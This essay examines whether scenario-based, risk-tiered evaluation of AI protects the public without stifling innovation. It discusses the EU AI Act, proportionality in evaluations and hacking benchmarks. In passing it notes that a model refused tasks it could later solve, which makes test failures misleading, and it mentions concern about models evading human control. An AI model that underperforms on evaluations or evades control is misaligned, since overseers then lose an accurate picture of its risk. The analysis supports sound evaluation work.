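# Can scenario-based evaluation of AI protect the public without stifling innovation?

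## What scenario-based evaluation and risk tiers are

Scenario-based evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in a defined setting, with its users, task and possible harms specified beforehand. A risk tier is a category, set by a law or an organisation, that determines how much testing and oversight a use of AI, or an AI model, must undergo. Together they form a policy of testing rigorously where a failure could injure somebody, and lightly or not at all where it could not. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law built on this idea.

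Whether the policy protects the public without holding back useful products is partly a question of fact, but people also misunderstand each other when they discuss it because they use "model", "evaluation" and especially "tier" in different senses.

### Models, systems and the firms behind them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Today's models have usually learned from data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international conference of scientists, describes models as the engine of AI systems. People interact with the system, which combines one or more models with an interface, instructions, content filters and perhaps tools such as web search. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, is general-purpose, meaning it can do many kinds of tasks.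 One such model can therefore be part of thousands of systems that have little else in common.

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the AI Act's definitions of the organisations involved. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. A hospital that buys a chatbot to advise patients is a deployer, and the firm that sold it is a provider. If that firm built the chatbot on another company's model, the Act's term for the firm is "downstream provider". Knowledge is spread unevenly among these organisations, since the model's developer knows how the training went but not who will use the chatbot, and the hospital knows its patients but very little about the model.

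Evaluation covers all the ways of checking an AI system. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), the plan for a testing programme at the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a systematic determination of how far something meets its specified criteria. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, which lets anyone compare models at low cost. In red teaming, people or automated tools deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave. In field testing, ordinary people use the system under realistic conditions while evaluators record what happens.

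CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model can output from tests of what happens when a person has access to it. The first kind is usually called model-level evaluation. It examines what a model can do or tends to do regardless of the product it is used in, whereas a scenario test starts from the product.

### One model in two products

Suppose two firms license the same large language model. One builds a chatbot that recommends films, and the other builds a service that advises people with chest pain whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance.

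The film chatbot can suggest something dull, invent a film that does not exist, or offer a child something violent. The first two mistakes harm only the user, who loses an evening, usually notices, and can ask again. A sensible test therefore costs little. The firm can run a few hundred scripted requests, check that the titles exist and that the age ratings fit, and then watch whether customers keep using the chatbot.

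A service that advises people about chest pain carries more risk. About 10–15% of people who come to an emergency department with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, according to *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, and delays in restoring the supply are associated with higher mortality. Users ask because they don't know how serious their pain is, so they cannot easily spot a mistake. Mistakes can also harm people who never used the service, such as other patients in a waiting room full of users it alarmed needlessly.

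Some failures are hard to predict. *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education* reports that in a scenario about first aid for a heart attack, three chatbots added instructions for the Heimlich manoeuvre, spinal injuries and allergy injections. Such advice might be sound in other situations, but here it could distract someone from calling an ambulance.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) offers a worksheet for deciding what a useful test should contain. Experts in a field fill in the sector, the use case, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts, both good and bad, and the metrics. For the chest-pain service, the direct user is the person in pain, and the indirect users include relatives and emergency staff. The worst expected impact is a heart attack at home, and an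 obvious metric is the share of people with emergencies whom the service tells to wait. A few use cases can create a lot of work. Choong and colleagues generated 107 detailed scenarios from six use cases in financial services.

Testers can't give volunteers a heart attack, so they use what *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a proxy scenario, a safer or more tractable stand-in that keeps the features thought to matter. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used such scenarios to test a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced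 a barrier to care, such as insurance. This produced 16 variants of each version and 960 answers in all. The team compared the answers with the level of urgency that three physicians had assigned.

When the patient needed to go to the emergency department, 33 of 64 answers advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. For patients who only needed to watch their symptoms at home, 83 of 128 answers recommended more care. The 64 emergency answers covered only two illnesses, however, and a single asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed no emergencies in another 128 answers about textbook cases such as stroke. OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to the British doctors' magazine Pulse.

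Products also change, and *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions. The share of high-risk cases that received too little urgency ranged from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1. Comparing these figures with those of Ramaswamy and colleagues doesn't measure progress, because the cases differ. The two sets of figures show how much a result depends on the model and on the cases testers pick.

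It also depends on whether people take part. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, all older than those above. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When 1,298 members of the public worked through the same scenarios, those with a model's help named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Some users left out symptoms, and some did not take up a correct suggestion. Much of the failure arose in the conversation between user and model, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

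The two products' uses can overlap, though, because somebody will eventually mention a tight chest to the film chatbot. The European Commission's text of the Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

### Two things called tiered evaluation

In one sense, tiered evaluation means sorting uses into classes that carry different duties. The film chatbot goes into a class with few or no duties, and the chest-pain service into one with many. The sorting happens before anyone has seen a test result and depends on what could go wrong if the product failed. Regulators and companies can sort models the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities, computing power and reach among the factors that set a tier for general-purpose AI.

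In the other sense, tiered evaluation means starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) arranges evaluation methods along a range from scripted tests on a computer to studies in real settings. Studies in real settings need large and varied groups of participants, and many individual teams may be unable to sustain such work. The economic argument for starting with cheap tests is that a firm should not have to pay for a field study to learn what scripted questions would have shown. This approach is better called "escalating evaluation", with "risk tier" kept for the classes.

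Risk tiers and escalating tests can each exist without the other. A law might put the chest-pain service in a high-risk class and require every test on the list from the start. A company might put all its products, including the film chatbot, through the same basic first test and use the results to decide what follows, without sorting the products into classes. A programme can also have several levels of testing without escalating. The ARIA plan has three (model testing, red teaming and field testing), but each serves its own purpose, and a worrying result at one level does not trigger the next.

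Many arguments confuse escalating evaluation with risk tiers. The claim that tiering costs little because most products will stop at the first cheap test applies to escalating evaluation. It isn't a defense of a statute that requires the full set of tests for a whole class. The complaint that officials draw arbitrary lines between uses applies to risk tiers, but not to escalating evaluation without classes. Risk tiers fail when someone puts a dangerous use in a class with light requirements, whereas the danger in escalating evaluation is that the first test gives false reassurance and no further tests follow.

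### The Collingridge dilemma

The dispute stems from a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Before the chest-pain service launches, for example, there are no records of what happened to people who followed its advice. Some years later there may be plenty, but by then clinics may have rearranged their telephone lines and staffing around it.

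Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. This adds to Collingridge's version the point that a rule can become as hard to remove as a technology.

Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge, who did not consider control hopeless, advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, keep looking for errors after launch, and prefer choices that are cheap to undo. When the cost of a remedy was unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less. *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* (2010) goes further and questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power.

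By this standard the film chatbot hardly poses a dilemma, because its owner can easily correct it or switch it off, though the model it runs on may pose a serious one. Bengio and colleagues note that when many products depend on a single model, a fault can spread to all of them, and repairs after deployment disrupt the organisations that rely on it. Scenario-based evaluation is meant to ease the early half of the dilemma by providing some knowledge of harm before launch, and how much it helps depends on how well the tests predict that harm.

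### Two kinds of error, and what "stifling" could mean

Anyone who decides whether a product may go ahead can make the mistake of approving a harmful deployment or of delaying or blocking a useful one. Schwartz and colleagues give an example of the second mistake in the ARIA plan, where people decline to deploy a system because of a risk "that is not genuine".

The chest-pain service can make the same two errors with every user. Of 1,000 emergency patients with chest pain, 100 to 150 have acute coronary syndrome. A service that sent all 1,000 to hospital would miss no one, but it would also send 850 to 900 people without the condition, though some of them would have another serious illness. A more relaxed service would send fewer people needlessly but miss some heart attacks. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that the two errors are not equally harmful, since a missed emergency can kill and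 a needless visit mostly uses up care. A regulator who raises the pass mark makes a similar trade-off, with fewer harmful products on the market but more useful ones held back, and only a more accurate test reduces both errors at once.

Whether a system is harmful or useful also depends on what people would use without it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people in the control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition than people with a language model. If the control group had done much worse, the same error-prone chatbots would have been an improvement, and blocking them would have been a mistake.

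"Stifling innovation" is an even looser phrase, and people who use it may have any of several measures in mind. The number of new firms entering a market shows whether newcomers can afford to comply with the rules, but not what established firms drop. Patents are easy to count, but many useful software products are never patented. The number of product launches is closer to what the public receives. Delay, the time between a working product and its release, matters most where people are going without something they need. Price shows whether firms pass the cost of testing on to customers. A rule can do badly on one measure without affecting the others. For example, it might delay a product by six months without deterring any firm from making it.

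All of these measures treat more innovation as better. Genus and Stirling criticise European Union policy for the same assumption, that innovation is good regardless of its kind or the alternatives it shuts out. A count of launches counts the film chatbot and the chest-pain service equally, even if the chest-pain service doesn't work.

Supporters of scenario-based evaluation argue that testing each use of AI, with more testing where more harm is possible, catches dangerous deployments and places almost no burden on harmless ones. Some critics are concerned about innovation and argue that risk tiers still impose costs, delays and uncertainty on inventors. Others are concerned about safety and argue that tests organised by use will miss some serious risks because those risks exist in a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

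## The case for testing by use and scaling tests to risk

Supporters of scenario-based evaluation argue that, although the chest-pain service and the film chatbot share a model, the service is more dangerous mostly because of who is asking and what they do with the answer. If so, a law that bases the amount of testing only on the model will burden harmless products that run on large models and overlook dangerous ones that run on small models.

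### Size as a stand-in for danger

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the firms supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It defined large models by the cost of training them and the amount of computation used. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that a law that excluded them could give the public "a false sense of security".

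Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that safety protocols were necessary. He asked for an evidence-based replacement for the size threshold but did not say what it should be.

A year earlier, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, legislators had proposed extra tiers for general-purpose models. Google (2023) sent the negotiators a fuller version of the same objection in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It argued that two developers could use equal amounts of computation and produce models that differ in safety, because only one vets its data and tests its model continuously. Better training methods also let small models do what once required large ones, as does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the behaviour of a larger one. The number of users is no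 better a guide to risk, because nobody knows it until after launch, and a tool with a few users in critical posts can do more damage than one that millions use for trivial tasks. Google preferred the comparison with crash tests, which measure how a car performs, regardless of how it was made.

Google had a commercial interest, since it develops such models and would have been subject to the new duties. The paper also opposes compulsory testing by outsiders, calls a duty to test products before launch "disproportionate", and prefers voluntary codes. This is in tension with the crash-test comparison, because a crash test does little for public safety if the manufacturer can decline it. The argument about computation can still be right. Google conceded the best point against it, that larger models are more capable when architecture, training method and data stay the same. It replied that capability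 still differs from risk, since a weak model in a high-risk job may do more harm than a strong one elsewhere. It also accepted that the Act should allow for some risks that are not tied to a particular use.

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a large Ford pickup that a careful driver takes through town at 10 miles per hour with a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90. The Fiat is more dangerous even though the pickup is more powerful. The paper's more informative example is a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which may do well in similar hospitals but badly on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The model is the same in both places, so a threshold based on size cannot be used to separate the good deployment from the bad one.

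They would keep computing power as a trigger for a closer look, but their main proposal is disclosure of training data. An industry body or a government agency would use this information to rate each model's fitness for particular fields, much as a ratings board labels video games. The ratings would help a hospital choose a model, but they are a weaker check than trying the product out. No inventory of training data would have revealed the failures in conversation that Bean and colleagues observed.

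### Misuse, and a premise that goes further than its conclusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general form of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They hold that, with few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningful only if they specify a context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also write. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email cannot see. To make sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would therefore have to stop it from writing any emails, including marketing and invitations.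 They see the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model are ordinary questions about laboratory work.

This is a strong argument against relying on a model to prevent its own misuse, but a weaker argument for scenario-based evaluation than it first appears. A firm that tested an email assistant in its intended setting, with honest users, would also find nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, and they want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers can now do. They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which they think developers should train models to refuse because it is harmful in any context. Their essay doesn't cover bad medical or legal advice, where they think studying models makes sense. A reply, *AI safety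 is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules either way don't help.

Judgements about context also go out of date when models improve, even if the context of use changes much less. In early 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited research finding that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, compared with the tools attackers already had. By June 2026 the White House was asking leading laboratories for voluntary early access to new models. According to AI Central's *Free to Build*, a commentary on American AI policy, one reported reason was that Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit such flaws.

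### What a test should look for

Supporters also argue that context should determine what to test for, as well as how much to test. Engineers outside AI already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) observes that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means a defined range of roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Work on advanced general-purpose models is usually "upstream", concerned for example with whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

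Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, bases a legal framework on the different ways AI systems harm people. Autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles and surgical robots can injure people, so the goal for them is safety. Systems that allocate scarce goods such as jobs and credit should be fair and explainable. Systems that help impose penalties, as in criminal sentencing, should be accurate and explainable. For systems that recognise things such as medical images or faces, the goals are accuracy, robustness and privacy. For systems that generate text or pictures, the goals are to limit misuse and the infringement of other people's rights.

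When a product falls into several of these categories, Park would apply the rules for the task it performs. The chest-pain service generates text, but its task is to judge how urgent a patient's condition is. Testing whether it copies other people's writing would not show how well it does that.

Park contrasts this with the European Union's approach, which imposes one package of requirements on everything it classes as high-risk. He likens that approach to chemotherapy, which acts on the whole body, and his own to targeted radiation. He argues that regulators could cut costs without losing protection by dropping the requirements that do not fit the harm. A lift should be safe, for example, but requiring it to be "transparent" merely because it contains AI helps nobody. He also cites a British government complaint that the EU's high-risk class can include software that looks for superficial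 scratches on machinery, because the machinery is part of critical infrastructure. Park makes an exception for national security, where a government that wants to control the export of a powerful model has to define the model itself.

Park's description of the AI Act is a little harsh, since the Act's drafters also meant to fit rules to risks. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Act's Recital 26, which calls for tailoring rules "to the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate". Park and the drafters disagree mainly about how finely to divide risks into classes.

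The intended use of an AI product can even determine a numerical limit on how much its answers may vary. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) draw on DBOT, a system they built to value companies as a well-known finance professor does. The professor gives the same answer if asked twice on the same day with no new information, but DBOT's answers vary. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc write that they would trust it much less if the figure were 30%. An architect asking for house designs might welcome that much variation, whereas a patient asking about suicidal thoughts needs consistent advice. Dhar and Sedoc conclude that governments cannot regulate AI itself and should instead regulate its uses, with a stated limit on variation for each.

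### "Regulate use, not models" in 2026

Lawmakers have since taken up the slogan. AI Central describes a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress, published in June 2026, that would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate deployment. In May 2026, Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law, which had put duties on both developers and deployers. The replacement rules apply at the point of use and include disclosure requirements and a right to human review of important decisions.

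However, not everyone who repeats the slogan wants scenario-based evaluation. Writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault (2025) points out in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that no single law governs how firms build computers, while a person who commits a crime with one is liable. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to start from each industry's existing laws. A liability rule like the one Perault describes takes effect after someone has been harmed, and it need not involve testing. For the chest-pain service, it would give a bereaved family a claim but might leave the hospital with no test results to read before buying.

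A commentary in Fortune (2026) uses the argument from context against one-off testing before launch. If safety depends on context, such a test would have to cover every task, tool and setting the system might later encounter, including tools that do not exist yet. That is impossible, so the commentary proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on how societies supervise drivers and doctors. The objection is fair against any scheme that treats a passed test as permanent clearance. It is weaker when a product has a narrow purpose, because its provider can describe most of the situations that matter.

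Another objection to testing by use is that it duplicates work. If a thousand products share a faulty model, testing each use means finding the same fault a thousand times. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the United Kingdom, which regulates only the use of AI, could reduce the total burden by having one regulator also address the design of the underlying models. Supporters of testing by use have no good reason to oppose this for faults that all the products share, and testing by use would still cover failures that differ between products.

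### Suitable, necessary and balanced

The principle of testing more where more harm is possible is hard to apply because it doesn't specify which test a regulator should demand. The most careful attempt to specify this is *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science* that grew out of workshops at the European AI Office. Several of its authors work at that office but wrote in a personal capacity. The article covers the most advanced general-purpose models, whose providers have had a duty under the AI Act since August 2025 to evaluate risks that could affect society at large. Its scenarios therefore describe routes to harm, such as a criminal using a model to find unknown flaws in software, rather than a product's intended use. The same reasoning applies to products with little change.

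The case rests on proportionality, a principle that binds every EU regulator. It requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and Mougan and colleagues turn each requirement into a question about evaluations.

An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least some minimum of information about the risk in question. They suggest judging this by four criteria:

- A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions of actual use, including messy inputs, missing information and human behaviour.
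- A sensitive one registers meaningful differences between models. If every model gets full marks, or none gets any, the evaluation says little.
- A specific one measures something that matters to the harm, such as a step that an attacker would have to complete.
- A rigorous one follows the science of measurement, so that it measures what it is supposed to measure and gives similar results when somebody repeats it.

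The criteria are matters of degree, and a test can do well on one and badly on another. The textbook emergencies in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues were specific, but ChatGPT Health missed none of them, so those cases could not have shown whether a later version was better.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation gives at least as much information with a lower burden. The burden consists of intrusion and resources. An evaluation is intrusive when, for instance, evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt a running service. The resources include what is needed to develop the evaluation and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it.

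To illustrate the rule, suppose that test A provides 40 units of information at a burden of 10, test B provides 40 at a burden of 25, and test C provides 70 at a burden of 60. A regulator may not demand B, because A provides the same information with less burden. A and C both remain options, because no less burdensome test provides as much information as either. On a chart of information against burden for every available evaluation, the remaining options form an edge that economists call a Pareto frontier. Along this edge, more information always means more burden. A single test method can produce many points on the chart, because evaluators can run it with more or fewer tasks, or give the model better tools.

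Balancing means choosing a point on the frontier where the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. The choice depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how confident the evaluators are in their estimate, and how large the provider is. A burden that is minor for a large company might be excessive for a small one. When nobody has yet estimated the risk, Mougan and colleagues would use early indicators to guide the choice, such as the volume of training data and the number of potential users. These indicators resemble the proxies that Google rejected, but here they determine only where testing starts, and evaluators can revise that choice after seeing the results.

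The article recommends escalating evaluation, so that evaluators don't have to guess the right point in advance. Testing might begin with multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails a simplified version of a dangerous task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and testing can stop. Otherwise evaluators move on to more realistic tasks, with longer running times and more tools, until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar rule. Mougan and colleagues add that EU law also includes a precautionary principle, which favours further testing while doubt remains.

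### Three tests of hacking ability

The article illustrates the method with three published benchmarks that all measure how well a model can find or exploit flaws in software whose code is public.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) describes the cheapest of the tests discussed here. (Mavroudis is also an author of the *Science* article.) It used a version of Nginx, a common web server, into which the organisers of a competition had planted 14 flaws. Each model received the files containing the flaw and the name of the type of crash to cause, and had up to 15 attempts to write an input that caused it. A complete run cost from just over $1 to $327, depending on the model. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw when given the right file will probably not find one among thousands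 of files.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is the middle option, with 40 tasks from 31 real projects. Mougan and colleagues judge it closer to the conditions security experts work in. Its tasks cover more of the steps in an attack, so evaluators can see where a model gets stuck, but they have to set up and coordinate several systems.

The most expensive of these tests is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. A model receives a project's code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. The study used more than $40,000 of paid access to models and 1,000 hours on specialised chips to test eleven models and four sets of supporting software. Testing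 one model would cost far less.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each benchmark is on the frontier, because neither of the other two provides as much information at a lower cost. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym only when there are signs of higher risk.

The example also shows how quickly the first test in a series can become too easy. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024, had already solved 13 of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks well over a year before the *Science* article appeared. The duty to evaluate applies to the most advanced models, and if nearly all of them pass the first test, nearly all will go on to the second, so the first adds cost without narrowing the group. Mougan and colleagues list saturation as a reason to escalate, so their procedure would still work, but the saving from testing in stages would be lost.

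A model's failure on a test can also mislead. Ristea and Mavroudis report that o1-preview refused some tasks and later solved them, so an evaluator who stopped at the refusal would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do them. In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right weak point but never wrote a web address long enough to trigger the crash. Such failures are weak evidence for ruling out danger, which is presumably why the article calls for a failure that is convincing and unambiguous.

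The tests at the top of the ladder have changed too. Mougan and colleagues describe CyberGym as a highly realistic test of finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish. But its main version, unlike a harder setting, gives the model a description of the flaw, often with its approximate location, which a criminal looking for unknown flaws would not have. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the original, have since built a successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, because, they argue, existing benchmarks did not cover the whole cycle from discovery to repair. It uses 920 flaws in 139 projects. A law that named the four criteria would need amending less often than one that named particular tests, but it would leave more to argue about.

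Mougan and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Nobody has established how much information an evaluation must provide to count as suitable. Researchers also have no agreed way to decide when two evaluations are "equally effective", since one may reveal more about one part of a risk and less about another, and both results carry measurement error. Nor do they know how far they can reduce cost and intrusion before an evaluation stops being informative. To help, Mougan and colleagues ask people who build evaluations to publish the burden of each one alongside its effectiveness. Even then, the final weighing will need what they call a "normative judgment", a decision about values.

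Evaluation results also cannot express risk on their own, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions. The paper finds little guidance on how to combine them with other information in a model of the risk. For example, the best model in 2025 solved 22% of the tasks in CyberGym, but that score does not show how many break-ins would follow from the model's release.

### What a cheap first test saves and what it misses

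The economic case for escalation is easiest to judge with numbers. The following example is invented, and its units could be hours or thousands of dollars.

Of 1,000 products, 50 are harmful. A full test costs 100 units per product and catches 90% of the harmful ones. A first test, called a screen, costs 5 units per product. It flags 80% of the harmful products and mistakenly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

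Giving all 1,000 products the full test costs 100,000 units and catches 45 of the 50 harmful ones. Under escalation, every product first takes the screen, which costs 5,000 units in total and flags 40 harmful products and 95 harmless ones. Giving those 135 the full test costs another 13,500 units and catches 36 of the 40 harmful products. Escalation therefore costs 18,500 units. It saves 81,500 units but misses nine more harmful products, a saving of about 9,056 units per additional miss. Escalation is worthwhile only if the additional missed products each do less damage than that on average, or about 91 times the cost of one full test.

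Now suppose a better screen costs the same but flags 95% of the harmful products. The total cost rises slightly, to 19,250 units, because more products go on to the full test. On average, the procedure now catches 42.75 harmful products, only 2.25 fewer than fully testing every product would, and it saves about 35,900 units for each additional harmful product missed.

| Procedure | Total cost | Harmful products caught | Saving per extra miss |
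|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every product | 100,000 | 45 | – |
| Screen flags 80% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 18,500 | 36 | about 9,056 |
| Screen flags 95% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 19,250 | 42.75 | about 35,900 |
| Screen flags 80% of harmful, 50% of harmless | 56,500 | 36 | about 4,833 |

The screen's sensitivity, the share of harmful products it flags, matters most. Raising it from 80% to 95% cuts the share of harmful products missed to a quarter of what it was, and the damage at which escalation stops being worthwhile rises almost fourfold. False alarms matter less. In the last row, the screen wrongly flags half of all harmless products, five times as many as before, yet the saving per extra miss falls only by about half. Anyone designing a first test should therefore accept a good many false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers. But a screen that flags everything is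 pure waste, because it brings the total to 105,000 units and catches the same 45 harmful products that full testing alone would have caught. HonestCyberEval is approaching this point for strong models.

The calculation assumes that the full test catches the same share of harmful products among those the screen sends on to it as it would among all products. In practice, the two tests may miss some of the same products. If the five harmful products that the full test would miss are all among the ten that the screen misses, escalation catches 40 and adds only five misses, and the saving per extra miss rises to 16,300 units. This overlap makes the screen look better only because the full test would have missed those five products anyway.

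Supporters can fairly say that full testing of every product is too demanding a standard to compare escalation with, because few regulators or firms have 100,000 units to spend. With 18,500 units and no screen, a regulator could fully test 185 products and, if it picked them at random, would catch about eight harmful ones. Screening first catches 36 for the same money. When the testing budget is fixed, even a mediocre screen protects the public far better than full tests of a few products chosen at random.

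A risk tier can also serve as a screen, one that takes very little work because it requires only a description of the product. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful products that end up in the strict class. That share depends on how well a product's stated purpose predicts the harm it can do, so it will be low if dangerous products often have harmless descriptions.

In this calculation, whether a cheap first test is good enough depends on how much damage a missed product would do, which depends on how the product is used. A faulty film chatbot is unlikely to do damage that costs as much as 91 full tests, so its provider can start with a screen and usually stop there. A medical advice service could do that much damage in a day by telling people with heart attacks to wait until tomorrow. For such a service, it makes sense to require the full test from the start, or to use a screen only if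 it has been shown to miss very little. Mougan and colleagues don't estimate how much HonestCyberEval misses, so a regulator could not yet do this calculation for the paper's own example.

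## The case that tiered evaluation still burdens innovation

Most critics of tiered evaluation accept that advice about chest pain deserves more scrutiny than film recommendations. They object that every firm, even one with a harmless product, has to pay to work out which tier its product is in before any testing begins. Some firms with harmless products will drop them, and regulators will rarely hear about it because nobody reports products that were never built.

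### How a testing duty could stop a product

An evaluation costs about the same however many customers a product has. If it costs $100,000, a firm with a million customers can recover that by charging each of them ten cents more, while a firm with a thousand customers would need $100 from each. Small businesses that use AI but don't build it can face the same problem with paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told Colorado's governor in 2024 that a state AI bill could keep small firms from using tools that help them compete with larger ones. Mougan and colleagues would let regulators consider a provider's size when they weigh the burden. That would help small providers, but a product that misses a heart attack is just as dangerous to the patient when a start-up made it.

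Delay can hurt a company more than the price of the test. A start-up that spends $200,000 a month and has $2.4 million in the bank has a year to find paying customers, and a three-month review would use up a quarter of that time. In May 2026, the US government was extending its testing of leading models before release. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote on X that such oversight could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). In a longer article, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), Castro accepts that concerns about hacking are legitimate but calls compulsory government approval the wrong response.

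Castro was writing about approval of models, and sorting products by use partly answers the objection. Holding back a model delays everything built on it, including the film chatbot, while reviewing uses delays only the chest-pain service. The length of the delay also matters. Carvao reports that Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

Uncertainty about which tier a product falls into can deter a firm before it tests anything. If a start-up sees a 20% chance of landing in a tier that costs $500,000 to comply with, its expected cost is $100,000, and it has to pay a lawyer even if the product falls into the lower tier. A large firm with fifty products can spread that risk across them. A start-up with one product and less than $500,000 faces a 20% chance of closing. Definitions of regulated models cause similar trouble. The Center for Data Innovation's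 *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that defining "frontier" models too broadly would impose unnecessary rules on fairly benign ones. If evaluation escalated without tiers, the firm wouldn't have to work out which tier it was in, but it still wouldn't know how many rounds of testing to expect.

Large firms also find it easier to deal with regulators, because they have compliance staff and have often met the officials. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from laboratories whose revenue depends on approval. A firm with other income can hold out longer than a start-up. But large firms don't always act as if they expect to gain from such rules. Google argued against extra tiers in the EU, and xAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, challenged Colorado's law in court.

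The last worry is that the strict tier will grow over time. An official who lets a harmful product through may face an inquiry, while one who puts a harmless product in the strict tier rarely faces consequences. Each scandal is therefore likely to add products to that tier, and few events lead to their removal. Carvao finds the case for early testing of models defensible but warns that a safety review "can drift into a licensing regime" unless Congress defines which systems it covers and sets deadlines.

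### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

The main American test of these claims is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act. It classed a system as high-risk, regardless of the model's size, if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

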